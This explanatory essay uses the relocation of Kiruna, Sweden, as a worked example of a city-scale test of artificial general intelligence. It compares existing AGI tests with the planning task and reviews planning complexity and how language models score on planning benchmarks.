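# Planning a city as a test of artificial general intelligence

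## The question and the example used throughout

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human ability, though researchers dispute the definition. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

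One way to recognise such a system would be to give it a large piece of real work, such as planning the rebuilding of part of a city, and compare the result with what skilled people produce. This idea extends two proposals, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's services logistics planner (2018) and the AI researcher Richard Ngo's definition of AGI by time and team size (2023), to a job that takes people from many professions years. Could AI systems produce such a plan end to end, from physical and legal knowledge, and could anyone build a fair benchmark on the task?

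A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems with each other or with people. No established benchmark covers a whole urban project. Such a benchmark would most naturally test agents, which are AI systems that work on a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they find. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and often images, that produces text, code and tool commands.

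End-to-end planning means producing everything from the first brief to a plan that authorities can approve and contractors can build, with no human filling in the missing parts. If a system draws the streets and an engineer then has to work out where the sewers go, the engineer has done part of the planning. The system is compared with a skilled team of the planners, engineers, lawyers, cost estimators and others who would normally do the work together. The task is urban reconfiguration, a multi-year change to the layout, buildings, transport or utilities of an existing city. An existing city is harder to plan than an empty site because people already live there, pipes run under the streets and owners hold rights in the land.

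### The move of Kiruna

Kiruna, an iron-mining town in the far north of Sweden, is moving its centre because the mine is breaking up the ground beneath it. According to *Planprogram för Gruvstadspark 2* (Olsson, 2015), the municipality's planning programme for part of the old centre, the ore body is about 80 metres wide and 4 kilometres long and slopes in under the town. The damage therefore comes closer to the centre as the state-owned company LKAB mines deeper.

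LKAB's *We are moving a town* recounts that the municipality announced the move in 2004, in a press release headed "We're moving a town". The original phase covers around 6,000 people, 3,000 homes and 450,000 square metres of other premises. By 2035 the old centre should be gone and its replacement three kilometres to the east should be complete.

In August 2025 the job roughly doubled after LKAB revised its forecast of the ground damage in light of new findings about the ore body. LKAB's *Continued mining affects more of Kiruna* puts the addition at 6,000 people and 2,700 homes over ten years. Published totals differ slightly. LKAB's two figures for homes add up to 5,700, but its recruitment notice *Byggledare till Samhällsomvandlingen* (2026) gives about 5,400 homes and 12,000 people, or two thirds of Kiruna's population. Sweden's rural affairs minister, Peter Kullgren, spoke of 12,000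 people and 6,000 homes in an August 2026 article about the project in the property magazine Fastighetstidningen.

Much of the new centre already stands. The town hall was completed in 2018, a new secondary school and shops have opened, and the railway has been rerouted to a new station, according to North Sweden Business' *Kiruna's new center emerges*. The centre officially opened on 3 September 2022. On 19 and 20 August 2025, contractors drove the town's 672-tonne wooden church about five kilometres along a prepared route. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas' *Kiruna, na Suécia, está sendo movida de lugar, prédio por prédio* (2026) reports that 23 heritage buildings have been moved out of the old centre, some whole and some in pieces. Most of the others are being demolished. The replacement hospital, at just over 40,000 square metres, was still being designed and costed when the builder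 NCC announced its contract in 2026.

LKAB pays for most of this. Swedish minerals law requires the company to compensate those its mining displaces. *Färdplan for framtida samverkan* (2020), a joint statement by LKAB and the municipality, keeps this duty separate from the municipality's planning powers. By 2024 LKAB had paid out SEK 23 billion and set aside a further 9.5 billion for Kiruna and Malmberget, another mining community in the region. The company gives no final cost because it has chosen to mine deeper.

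The municipality had received compensation and agreed to build with it, but in May 2026 it announced a shortfall of SEK 1.8 billion. High North News' *Mining Company LKAB Supports Kiruna Municipality to Secure Relocation Process* reports that in June LKAB agreed to take over unfinished works that the municipality had estimated at about SEK 1.1 billion, and to pay up to about SEK 700 million for plots and properties. A companion agreement divides responsibility for land, plans, infrastructure and building until 2035.

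Several bodies of law apply. Under the Planning and Building Act, only the municipality can decide how to zone its land, a power Swedes call the planning monopoly. The Environmental Code governs impact assessments and sites of national interest, and heritage law protects particular buildings. In July 2026 the government judged the process too slow and told five state agencies to test ways of shortening it. The order, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Lantmäteriet, Länsstyrelsen i Norrbottens län, Riksantikvarieämbetet, Tillväxtverket och Trafikverket* (2026), also requires them to consult the armed forces, the Sámi Parliament and reindeer-herding communities, among others. A month later the government let LKAB buy 275 hectares of state land for the next phase, according to High North News' *Relocated Arctic Town*. LKAB will develop the land before handing it to the municipality.

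### What the planners had to deliver

Olsson's programme covers only one part of the old centre, with 1,458 registered residents. The municipality expected to draw up about five legally binding detailed plans from the programme. Together, the programme, LKAB's agreements and the plans for the new centre show fairly well what a complete plan contains.

- Surveys of the ground. LKAB measures its movement at least four times a year and forecasts when the damage will reach each district. Some facts are missing even so: municipal records mention two buried oil tanks, and in 2015 it was unclear whether they were still there.
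- A land-use plan in several layers. In April 2014 the council adopted a development plan for the new centre, with room for about 3,000 homes as well as shops, schools, the hospital and the church. Detailed plans then fix the permitted use of each area. In the old town they turn streets and housing into industrial land, with a strip of parkland (the "mine city park") as a buffer while people still live nearby.
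- Utilities. Ground movement damages water, sewage and district heating pipes first. Engineers mapped the lines in 2013 and then had to find where they could shut them off without disturbing the rest of the network.
- Phasing. The new town has to come before the dismantling of the old one, and roads have to stay open in between. If the replacement for the E10 highway came late, a "Plan B" would send about 1,500 heavy vehicles a day through town streets. County guidelines ask for 20 metres between small houses and a route for dangerous goods, and 40 metres for blocks of flats, but their table stops at 600 heavy vehicles a day. One house stands about 5 metres from the Plan B route and one block of flats about 14.
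- A budget. A contract between LKAB and the municipality sets the sum payable, the payment schedule, its indexation and the treatment of unforeseen costs.
- Compensation for residents. Owners can choose a new home or the market value of the old one plus 25 per cent, and LKAB (2025) added the offer of a rented flat for those who take the money. About 80 per cent have so far chosen a new home, as Fastighetstidningen reports, so the compensation scheme creates a demand for building land.
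- Permits. The detailed plans need an environmental impact statement. The county authority must approve any work on the church and on a listed tenement called Jerusalem, existing plans forbid the demolition of seven other buildings, and species rules protect the birds on a nearby lake.
- Consultation. Residents can comment on the programme, on each draft plan and again on the revised draft. After the council adopts a plan, affected parties have about three weeks to appeal.

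These items depend on one another in ways that are hard to guess from a list. For example, in December 2026 the plan for the new hospital could go forward only after an agreement with the local golf club. Kungjort's *Avtal med golfklubben säkrar plats för nytt sjukhus* (2026), from a website that summarises Swedish municipal decisions, reports that under the agreement the regional government will rebuild and rotate the club's driving range and pay for a permanent access road.

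The work is also slow. According to Palo and Mattsson Kauppi's *Detaljplan för Gruvstadspark 4, del av Nedre Norrmalm* (2023), planners began the detailed plan for Mine City Park 4, which covers part of a single neighbourhood, on 5 September 2022. A consultation in October 2023 drew 12 written responses. The environmental impact statement, AFRY's *Miljökonsekvensbeskrivning Detaljplan för Gruvstadspark 4, del av Nedre Norrmalm, Kiruna kommun* (2026), is 108 pages long. The council adopted the plan on 28 September 2026, a little over four years after planners began it.

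### Four meanings of "planning a project"

"Planning a city" can mean writing a plan, getting it approved, managing its execution or answering for the result. An AI system might do one of these jobs well and have no standing to do another.

Writing the plan means producing the documents, drawings and calculations listed above. In Kiruna, municipal planners, LKAB's engineers and outside consultants share that work.

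Bodies with legal power decide whether to approve a plan, and their decisions can depend on things that no drawing contains. The municipality and LKAB both applied to buy the same state land in 2026, and the government granted LKAB's application and refused the municipality's. The objection to the plan for Mine City Park 4 was partly political and partly a complaint about the quality of the written plan. Kungjort's *Detaljplan för Gruvstadspark 4 i Nedre Norrmalm antas* (2026) records 28 votes for adoption and 9 for sending the matter back for a deeper analysis of risks and consequences.

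Managing the execution means signing contracts, coordinating builders and changing the order of work when something goes wrong. Under the June 2026 agreement, LKAB takes this on, while zoning stays with the municipality.

Somebody also has to answer for the result, which can mean paying when the money runs out, defending the project in court and facing the voters. The municipality was responsible for the works it had promised to build, until it could no longer afford them. LKAB now bears the financial risk while it develops the new land. Software owns no money and holds no office, so a person or an institution would have to take this responsibility however good the software's plan was.

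End-to-end planning includes doing all the writing to a standard that would allow approval. It also includes revising the plan when construction or ground conditions differ from it, because a thirty-year plan soon becomes unusable if nobody updates it. It does not include running the building sites or the council's vote, since a test that depended on a real council's decision would measure local politics as well as planning.

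### The argument that AI could do it

The case for feasibility has five premises.

Premise 1: A computer can find a good enough plan with an affordable amount of computation.

Premise 2: The planner can obtain the physical facts and model them.

Premise 3: The planner can know the law and satisfy it.

Premise 4: The city can state what it wants well enough for someone to plan for it.

Premise 5: The planner can keep the plan coherent, and revise it, over years.

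Conclusion: An AI system could plan an urban reconfiguration end to end, as well as a skilled team does.

"Good enough" in Premise 1 means as good as the skilled team's plan, which is well short of perfect. Kiruna's planners relied on a forecast that turned out to underestimate the damage, and the municipality's budget fell short by SEK 1.8 billion. To match them, an AI system need not find the best possible plan, but it must search a very large number of combinations of sites, routes and dates for one that works.

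Premise 2 contains two claims, because a planner may have an excellent model of how rock deforms and still not know about an oil tank. Human teams send out surveyors to fill such gaps. An AI system could do the same. If it worked out for itself what to measure and where, and then ordered a survey, the surveyor's visit would not count as a human completing the plan.

Following the law in Premise 3 takes more than looking up rules. All of Kiruna is a site of national interest for its heritage, and the ground under the planned mine city park is also of national interest for its minerals. Olsson's programme has to respect both interests, although mining the ore means clearing the buildings above it.

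Premise 4 concerns wishes that residents and officials may not have stated or may not agree on. By 2015, LKAB and the municipality had agreed that the company would pay to move the church. They had not decided what to do with many other old buildings that the municipality's heritage studies had marked as worth keeping. A planner needs to know which of these buildings residents and officials would give up, and in exchange for what.

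For Kiruna, the time span in Premise 5 is 31 years, from the announcement in 2004 to the deadline in 2035. The revised forecast came 21 years in, after the new centre had opened, and every later decision about land, money and housing had to account for it.

The argument needs all five premises. If one fails, a weaker conclusion may still hold, in which people do the part that the AI system cannot. For example, a system that could not work out what residents want might still plan well for a town whose officials had already settled that question.

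## Tests that ask a machine to do real work

For decades the best-known test of machine intelligence was a conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a human interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes the Turing test if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which one is the person.

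*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, passed the test in five-minute games with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. The model had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games, mostly replied in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much about the world. Without that persona, its rate fell to 36%.

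The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They tended to be most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A machine therefore does well in this test by hiding knowledge that a city would need its planner to use. Jones and Bergen call it a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. Twenty years earlier, *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) summarised critics' complaints that the test relied too heavily on language and had no grounding in the physical world.

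### Doing people's jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* lists some of Nilsson's examples, which he took from an American employment database: meeting and convention planner, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult. He replied that humans do all of those things, so human-level AI must do them too.

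Nilsson also made the test easier to run. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), he required only that machines be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer has done so. This matters for city planning because a council might keep its human planners for legal or political reasons long after software could do their work.

To turn the idea into a practical test, MIRI suggested a list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each. Rodney Brooks distrusts exams of this kind. He recounts in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018) that a program beat students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in first-year calculus in 1961, but was nowhere near able to take the rest of the degree. Examiners write exams for people, and can assume that a person who passes has a general competence around the subject,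 but they can't assume this of a program. A system that passed every exam in the planning profession would therefore still need to be tested on producing a plan.

The employment test also counts jobs one at a time. A city plan needs a land-use planner, a sewer engineer, a lawyer and a cost estimator whose work fits together. A system might do each job acceptably and still put the new school and the pumping station on the same site.

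### The dialysis ward

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018), Brooks proposed replacing the Turing test with two jobs. The first is looking after an ageing person at home, which a robot would do. Eight years later, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no robot had solidly demonstrated even one of the physical tasks involved, such as helping somebody out of bed. The second job is services logistics planner, which needs no body. It involves planning a workplace along with its staff, machines and customers. The worked example is a dialysis ward, where machines clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed.

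The client gives the planner a fixed space inside an existing hospital, where some of the routes for people and pipes are already set. The client talks to the planner and sends it documents, such as spreadsheets, scanned images and films. However much general knowledge the planner brings, it must still take account of this particular building, the transport links around it and the expected patients' insurance.

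The planner delivers building specifications, an equipment list with a place for each item, staffing needs, instructions for organising the work, and analyses of the supplies the ward will use up and how people will behave there. It chooses the opening hours and the layout of beds and chairs, and works out how to transfer a patient who falls ill during a session. To move an entrance, it has to petition the hospital and show how the change would affect the flow of people elsewhere in the building. The clients then question the design, change their requirements and try to cut costs, and the planner has to insist on keeping the features that matter.

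Much of the difficulty lies in what the client never mentions. Brooks expects the planner to know enough about people to think of these things unprompted:

- Corridors and doors. Their widths and slopes have to suit deliveries of new equipment, cleaners, patients, and doctors in an emergency. Visitors should stay in their own areas without feeling locked in.
- Delayed patients. On a bad travel day several patients may arrive late at once. The ward needs a policy that encourages punctuality and a back-up for those who are late through no fault of their own, because a missed session can endanger a life.
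- Boredom. Patients and the relatives who come with them get bored in different ways. They want to know when a turn will start and finish, and the snacks that suit a visitor may not suit someone about to have dialysis.
- Privacy and rest. Patients expect some privacy at check-in, staff need break rooms, and the place should calm everyone who uses it.
- Questions from outsiders. An insurer will ask how the planner established that the design meets the fire code, which safety certificates the materials hold and what risks patients run apart from their illness.

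Kiruna's plans contain many details of this kind. An instruction to move the town centre would not mention the birds on the lake, the two oil tanks or the golf club's driving range, but a planner that overlooked them would produce an unusable plan.

Brooks also stipulates that the planner must design the first dialysis ward in the world. Otherwise, an enthusiast could propose training a system on thousands of existing wards and having it produce another. With no examples to learn from, the planner has to reason from what it knows about people, machines and hospitals. Brooks considers this fair to ask of human-level intelligence, since senior military officers can expect assignments of similar size when a conflict breaks out unexpectedly. One reader replied that people rarely design such things well on the first attempt, so a planner that did would be a superintelligence.

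The stipulation works better as a thought experiment than as a rule for a real test. A language model that has read about dialysis wards can't plan as if it had not, and the human designers have seen such wards too. A tester would need a truly new kind of facility, and would then have little idea what a good one looks like. Cities offer a milder form of novelty. Much of the work in Kiruna follows established rules, but the county's table of safe distances did not cover traffic levels as high as those on the "Plan B" route, so the planners had no ready-made answer there.

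Brooks admits that he has no simple metric for deciding whether the planner has passed. Judges of the Turing test can count wrong guesses, robot football has a winner, and the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American military contest for driverless vehicles, had a finishing time. He compares his planner to a doctoral student, whose ability no single multiple-choice test can establish. People could judge it only by challenging it continually and evaluating it over many years. His closest approximation to a pass mark is that the system should be as good as one could expect a person to be in similar circumstances. That standard is somewhat odd for a ward, since one person seldom designs the walls, the staffing and the medical procedures alone.

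Brooks has since written about language models, which would probably have to do such a job. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he argues that a model produces something that sounds like an answer but may not be accurate. He mentions lawyers whose briefs cited invented precedents. When he first used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed programming instructions that relied on functions that did not exist. He expects the useful products to be models that developers have constrained with other mechanisms, and he says coding assistants have made real progress in a narrow field. He also thinks the models still lack a proper long-term memory.

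Two of these criticisms bear directly on a planner. An insurer who asks about the fire code needs a real regulation and a real calculation, so the planner must be able to show where its claims come from. It must also be able to recall, perhaps years later, why it moved an entrance. But both criticisms are of a language model on its own, and a planner can instead be an agent that looks up the regulation before citing it and keeps its reasons in a file, as a human planning office does.

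In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks named the replacement of white-collar workers by language models as one of the two biggest themes of current hype. His main argument is that technologies take decades to reshape an economy because people have to install them, support them and change their habits. If he is right, a system could pass a planning test long before many cities used such systems.

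### Measuring a task by time and team size

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) replaces the single threshold for AGI with a scale. A system counts as a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when each expert has time t for the task. The time limit applies only to the humans, and the AI system can run for any length of time and in any number of copies. Ngo sets aside how much computing power this takes because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's supply.

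A few points on the scale give an idea of how it works:

- A 1-second AGI answers trivia questions and recognises objects in pictures.
- A 1-hour AGI sits exams, diagnoses patients and gives legal opinions.
- A 1-day AGI negotiates business deals and reviews scientific papers.
- A 1-month AGI founds a startup, supervises large projects and becomes proficient in new fields.
- A 1-year AGI beats human experts at basically everything.

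In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. He chose time as the measure because staying coherent over a long task is hard, even for people. A neural network also moves further from the situations it was trained on as a task goes on, and developers gather training data more slowly when each attempt takes weeks.

A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together on tasks for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outdo all of humanity working together for a year.

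Suppose that replanning a district takes 40 people five years, or 200 person-years. A system that beats any team of 40 people working for five years, on tasks in general, is a (5 years, 40)-AGI. The total alone does not determine a system's place on the scale, because time and people are not interchangeable. Two hundred people working for one year also put in 200 person-years, but they cannot observe five years of ground movement. For the same reason, meeting Ngo's definition of superintelligence does not guarantee that a system could do the project. The definition compares the system with eight billion people, who put in 40 million times as much labour, but only over one year.

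The definition is also stricter than city planning requires. "Any group" includes the 40 best specialists in the world, and the system has to beat them, but a useful planner only has to match one competent team. Because the definition covers tasks in general, a system that could plan districts and do little else would not qualify.

The district might require much less than a (5 years, 40)-AGI if the work divides well. Ngo claims that projects longer than a year can almost always be split into subtasks that don't need the full context of the whole. In that case, the work could be split into 200 pieces of one person-year each, and a 1-year AGI could do them all. If it could be split further, into 2,400 pieces of one person-month each, a 1-month AGI would be enough.

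Kiruna gives this claim some support. Its planners work through the old centre one detailed plan at a time, and no single person has to hold the whole move in mind.

But somebody has to decide how to divide the project, and notice when a change in one piece causes a problem in another. Two hundred pieces form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. In most pairs, the two pieces don't affect each other, and finding the pairs that do takes knowledge of the whole project. In Kiruna, few people would have guessed that the hospital depended on a golf club. If keeping the pieces consistent takes five years, that task is too long for a 1-year AGI, unless good records let one coordinator hand over to the next. Planning the district therefore requires something between a 1-year AGI and a (5 years, 40)-AGI, depending on how much of the coordination can be written down.

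Some readers doubted that length is the right measure. One commenter on Ngo's post described helping to design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of thinking about the device, the commenter had developed concepts specific to it and could say at once what a weaker laser would change. The commenter argued that summarising a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but that AI would be able to do it far sooner than the lidar work because it does not require inventing new concepts. Ngo replied that an expert who spent a month on a summary would be exploring concepts in much the same way. He agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise think.

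The lidar example is also a problem for splitting. Planners who spend years on one town presumably build up the same kind of knowledge about its ground, landowners and politics. If a new worker takes over every month, much of that knowledge is lost unless somebody has recorded it. Another commenter pointed out that becoming an expert, such as a surgeon, takes people more than a year. Such training is also hard to split, because five students who each learn a fifth of surgery cannot together replace one surgeon.

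Ngo also made separate forecasts for writing a plan and carrying it out. He thought it more than 50% likely that, by the end of 2025, neural networks would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world. He meant this as an average over many fields. For example, AI would write better business plans than any one person could, averaged across all the businesses that the consultancy McKinsey has advised. He also predicted that the best humans would still be better, though much slower, at robustly pursuing a plan over several days.

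The two forecasts are consistent because Ngo thought written plans were of limited use. In his view, the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and adjust. A city planner needs to write well, since councils and courts work from documents, but Kiruna's planners also had to adjust when LKAB revised its forecast of the ground damage. A system with only the first of Ngo's two abilities would have written a good plan for the damage originally forecast, but could not have adjusted it after the revision.

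In 2023, Ngo roughly guessed that the length of task AI could handle would grow tenfold every 18 months. He counted about 10,000 seconds in a day, so getting from one second to a day would take four tenfold steps, or six years. He therefore expected coherence over several days six to seven years after 2023. One commenter expected growth to speed up and put the same ability at around the end of 2027. A later reader judged that this faster forecast was holding up well against measured time horizons.

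### A secret task and a whole organisation

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes the "Turing-AGI Test", which people could run now. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

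Ng's test lets the judge ask for anything, as Turing's does, but doesn't require the machine to deceive the judge. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that put the Turing test into practice, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, which Ng considers economically useless. Ng's judge also keeps the task secret until the test begins. When developers know a benchmark's questions in advance, they tune their systems to those questions, at least indirectly, and a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence.

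This is a practical answer to the problem of novelty, because the judge only needs a job that the developers did not prepare for, even if people have done it before. The approach would be harder to apply to city planning. One person can invent a few days of call-centre work, but a convincing urban project needs ground surveys, property records, accounts and local rules that agree with one another. The obvious source is a real town, but towns such as Kiruna publish their plans, so the developers may already have trained the machine on them.

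OpenAI's highest level of AI comes closest to a city in scale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had defined five levels for its own use, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an organisation.

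At the time, OpenAI put itself at level 1 and thought it was approaching level 2, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Level 3 already included systems that act on a user's behalf for several days.

The list gives labels but no tasks or scoring rule. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was supposed to fall on the list, given that OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, classifies the higher levels as superintelligence.

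"The work of an organisation" is also an awkward measure for a city. Organisations make plans, but they also sign contracts, borrow money and answer to courts. No single organisation does all the work in Kiruna, so an AI system could do the work of the municipality or of LKAB and still have to negotiate with the other.

### The tests compared

The last row of the table adds the city-scale test for comparison.

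| Test | Individual or team | Length of the work | Novelty | Who judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 2025 version | One person | 5 minutes | Free conversation | Members of the public | Interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human |
| Employment test | One worker per job | As long as the job takes | Existing jobs | Left open | Acceptable work; progress is the fraction of jobs covered |
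| Services logistics planner | One person | Left open | The first facility of its kind | Left open; evaluation over many years | As good as one could expect a person to be |
| t-AGI | One expert | t | Left open | Left open | Beats most experts on most cognitive tasks |
| (t,n)-AGI | n people | t | Left open | Left open | Beats any group of n people |
| Turing-AGI Test | One skilled professional | Several days | Secret until the test starts | The person who designs the task | As good as a skilled human |
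| OpenAI's level 5 | One organisation | Left open | Left open | Left open | Does the work of an organisation |
| City-scale test | A skilled team | Years | A particular town, partly familiar methods | Undecided | As good as the skilled team |

Only the two tests that fit into a few days have a definite judge. An interrogator can read the whole conversation, and Ng's judge can watch the whole week of work. Someone who began judging a plan for Kiruna in 2004 would still have to wait nine more years to see how it turned out.

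## What planning means in computer science and how hard it is

Premise 1 of the feasibility argument was that a computer can find a good enough plan with an affordable amount of computation. Computer scientists have worked on automated planning since the early 1970s, and they mean something narrower by the word than a town planner does. In classical planning, the simplest version, a problem consists of:

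- States. A state is a full list of which facts are true at one moment.
- Actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take the action, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
- A start state.
- A goal, which is a list of facts that must be true at the end.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a state in which the goal is true. A planner is a program that looks for one. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which puts the general rules in one file and the objects, start and goal in another. The definition assumes that the planner has a complete description of the start state, that an action always has the same effect, and that the goal is settled, though people in a real town may still disagree about it.

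### Replacing a water main

Suppose a street has a bus line on it and an old water main under it. The town wants a new main, with the street open and the bus back on its usual route afterwards. Three yes-or-no facts describe each state: whether the bus uses the street, whether the street is open and whether the main is new.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the bus | The bus uses the street | The bus uses a parallel street |
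| Close the street | The street is open and the bus is on the parallel street | The street is closed |
| Replace the main | The street is closed and the main is old | The main is new |
| Reopen the street | The street is closed | The street is open |
| Bring the bus back | The street is open and the bus is on the parallel street | The bus uses the street |

The five actions form a valid plan when taken from top to bottom. The other 119 of the 5! = 120 possible orders all fail at some step. Closing the street first, for example, breaks a precondition because the bus is still running there.

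A computer can solve this by brute force, since three yes-or-no facts allow only 2³ = 8 states. But every extra fact doubles the number of states. A programme covering 100 such streets has 300 facts and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Choosing locations involves similar numbers. Twenty facilities can be assigned to 20 sites in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways. A computer that checked a billion layouts a second would take 77 years to finish. With 25 facilities and 25 sites, it would take about 490 million years.

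### What the theorems prove

The growth in the number of possibilities doesn't by itself show that a problem is hard, because there may be a better method than checking them all by brute force. Complexity theory is the study of how much time or memory the best possible method would need as problems get larger.

Computer scientists call the choice of locations the quadratic assignment problem. The planner knows how many trips people make between each pair of facilities and how far apart the sites are. It looks for the layout with the smallest total travel distance, calculated by multiplying trips by distance for each pair and adding the results. Moving a school changes its distance to every other facility, so the planner can't settle the sites one at a time. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed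 power of the problem's size) could also be used to solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time.

Classical planning is probably harder still. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. When Bylander restricted the problem by limiting the number or kind of preconditions and effects, some versions became solvable in polynomial time, while others stayed NP-hard.

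Planning is hard partly because even the shortest plan can be very long. For example, suppose a row of switches works like a binary counter. An operator can turn a switch on only if all the switches to its right are on, and doing so turns those off. Starting with every switch off, turning on all n switches takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is over a billion for 30 switches.

Uncertainty makes planning harder. If actions have chance effects, the planner cannot observe everything, and a plan may be of any length, then the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. This result holds only when there is no time limit. Kiruna's deadline is 2035. If a project has finitely many steps, with finitely many options and observations at each, a computer could in principle check every possible plan.

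### Why towns get planned anyway

These theorems concern the hardest possible cases. They limit any step-by-step procedure, including those that planning offices follow, yet these offices still produce plans. Real towns also lack some features that make the worst cases so hard. For example, a street may close a handful of times in 30 years rather than a billion times. If the length of the plan grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a computer can check a proposed plan quickly, and deciding whether a plan exists falls from PSPACE to the easier class NP.

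People's ability to handle hard planning problems doesn't prove that software can, because experience may lead people to good ideas that a program would never find. But programs can use shortcuts too. In the layout problem, every assignment of facilities to sites is allowed, and only the best one is hard to find. A program can start with any layout and swap two facilities whenever that reduces total travel. Twenty facilities form only 190 pairs, so each round of checks is quick. The search may stop at a layout that isn't the best, but Premise 1 only requires one as good as a skilled team's.

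Planners also use heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. One old heuristic assumes that actions never make anything false. In the water main example, the bus would then still run on its old street after being diverted, and the street would still be open after being closed. The heuristic therefore counts only three steps, which are diverting the bus, closing the street and replacing the main. The true answer is five, because the street must also be reopened and the bus returned to its old route. The estimate is wrong but still useful for comparing states. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) ranked puzzles by this heuristic and by the length of their shortest plans. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 across three sets of puzzles, where 1 would be perfect. They tested only small puzzles,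 with shortest plans of at most 12 steps.

A large project also needs some way of dividing the work. Hierarchical planning breaks a big task into smaller and smaller tasks until only actions that somebody can carry out remain. Suppose a planner first decides which five of the 20 facilities go in each of four districts, and then arranges each district separately. The second stage has only 4 × 5! = 480 arrangements to check. But if the clinic should have gone in another district, rearranging facilities within the districts won't fix the mistake. A good planner therefore reconsiders which facilities go in which district when the arrangements within them turn out badly.

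Contingent planning handles missing information by producing a plan with branches. For example, a crew digs a trial pit and follows one branch if it finds an oil tank and another if it doesn't. Kiruna's "Plan B" for the delayed highway was a branch of this kind. But 20 independent yes-or-no unknowns can produce 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, so no team writes a branch for each.

Teams mostly replan when something unexpected happens, and they don't have to start from scratch. In *ALAS* (Chang and Gerng, 2025), software agents repair only the part of a schedule that a disruption affects, and the system did well on factory scheduling problems with unexpected disruptions. Replanning is easy as long as the earlier steps were reversible. A town can move a bus line again, but replanning won't bring back a building it demolished by mistake, so a planner should work out the contingencies for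 irreversible steps in advance.

### Language models on planning tests

Early language models were poor at even small planning problems. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark for planning and for reasoning about change, used Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which the planner restacks blocks one at a time. GPT-4 fell short on most kinds of Blocksworld test. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, on versions of the puzzle with misleading or random names. o1 solved 247 of 600 problems with misleading names when given one example, and 224 of 600 with random names and no example. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each.

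These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The problems were much harder than PlanBench's, which had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps. The new set went up to 477 blocks, with plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that had won one of the competition's tracks, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

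The totals conceal large differences between domains, each of which had 45 problems:

| Domain | What the planner must arrange | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 44 | 23 |
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern of tiles | 25 | 21 |
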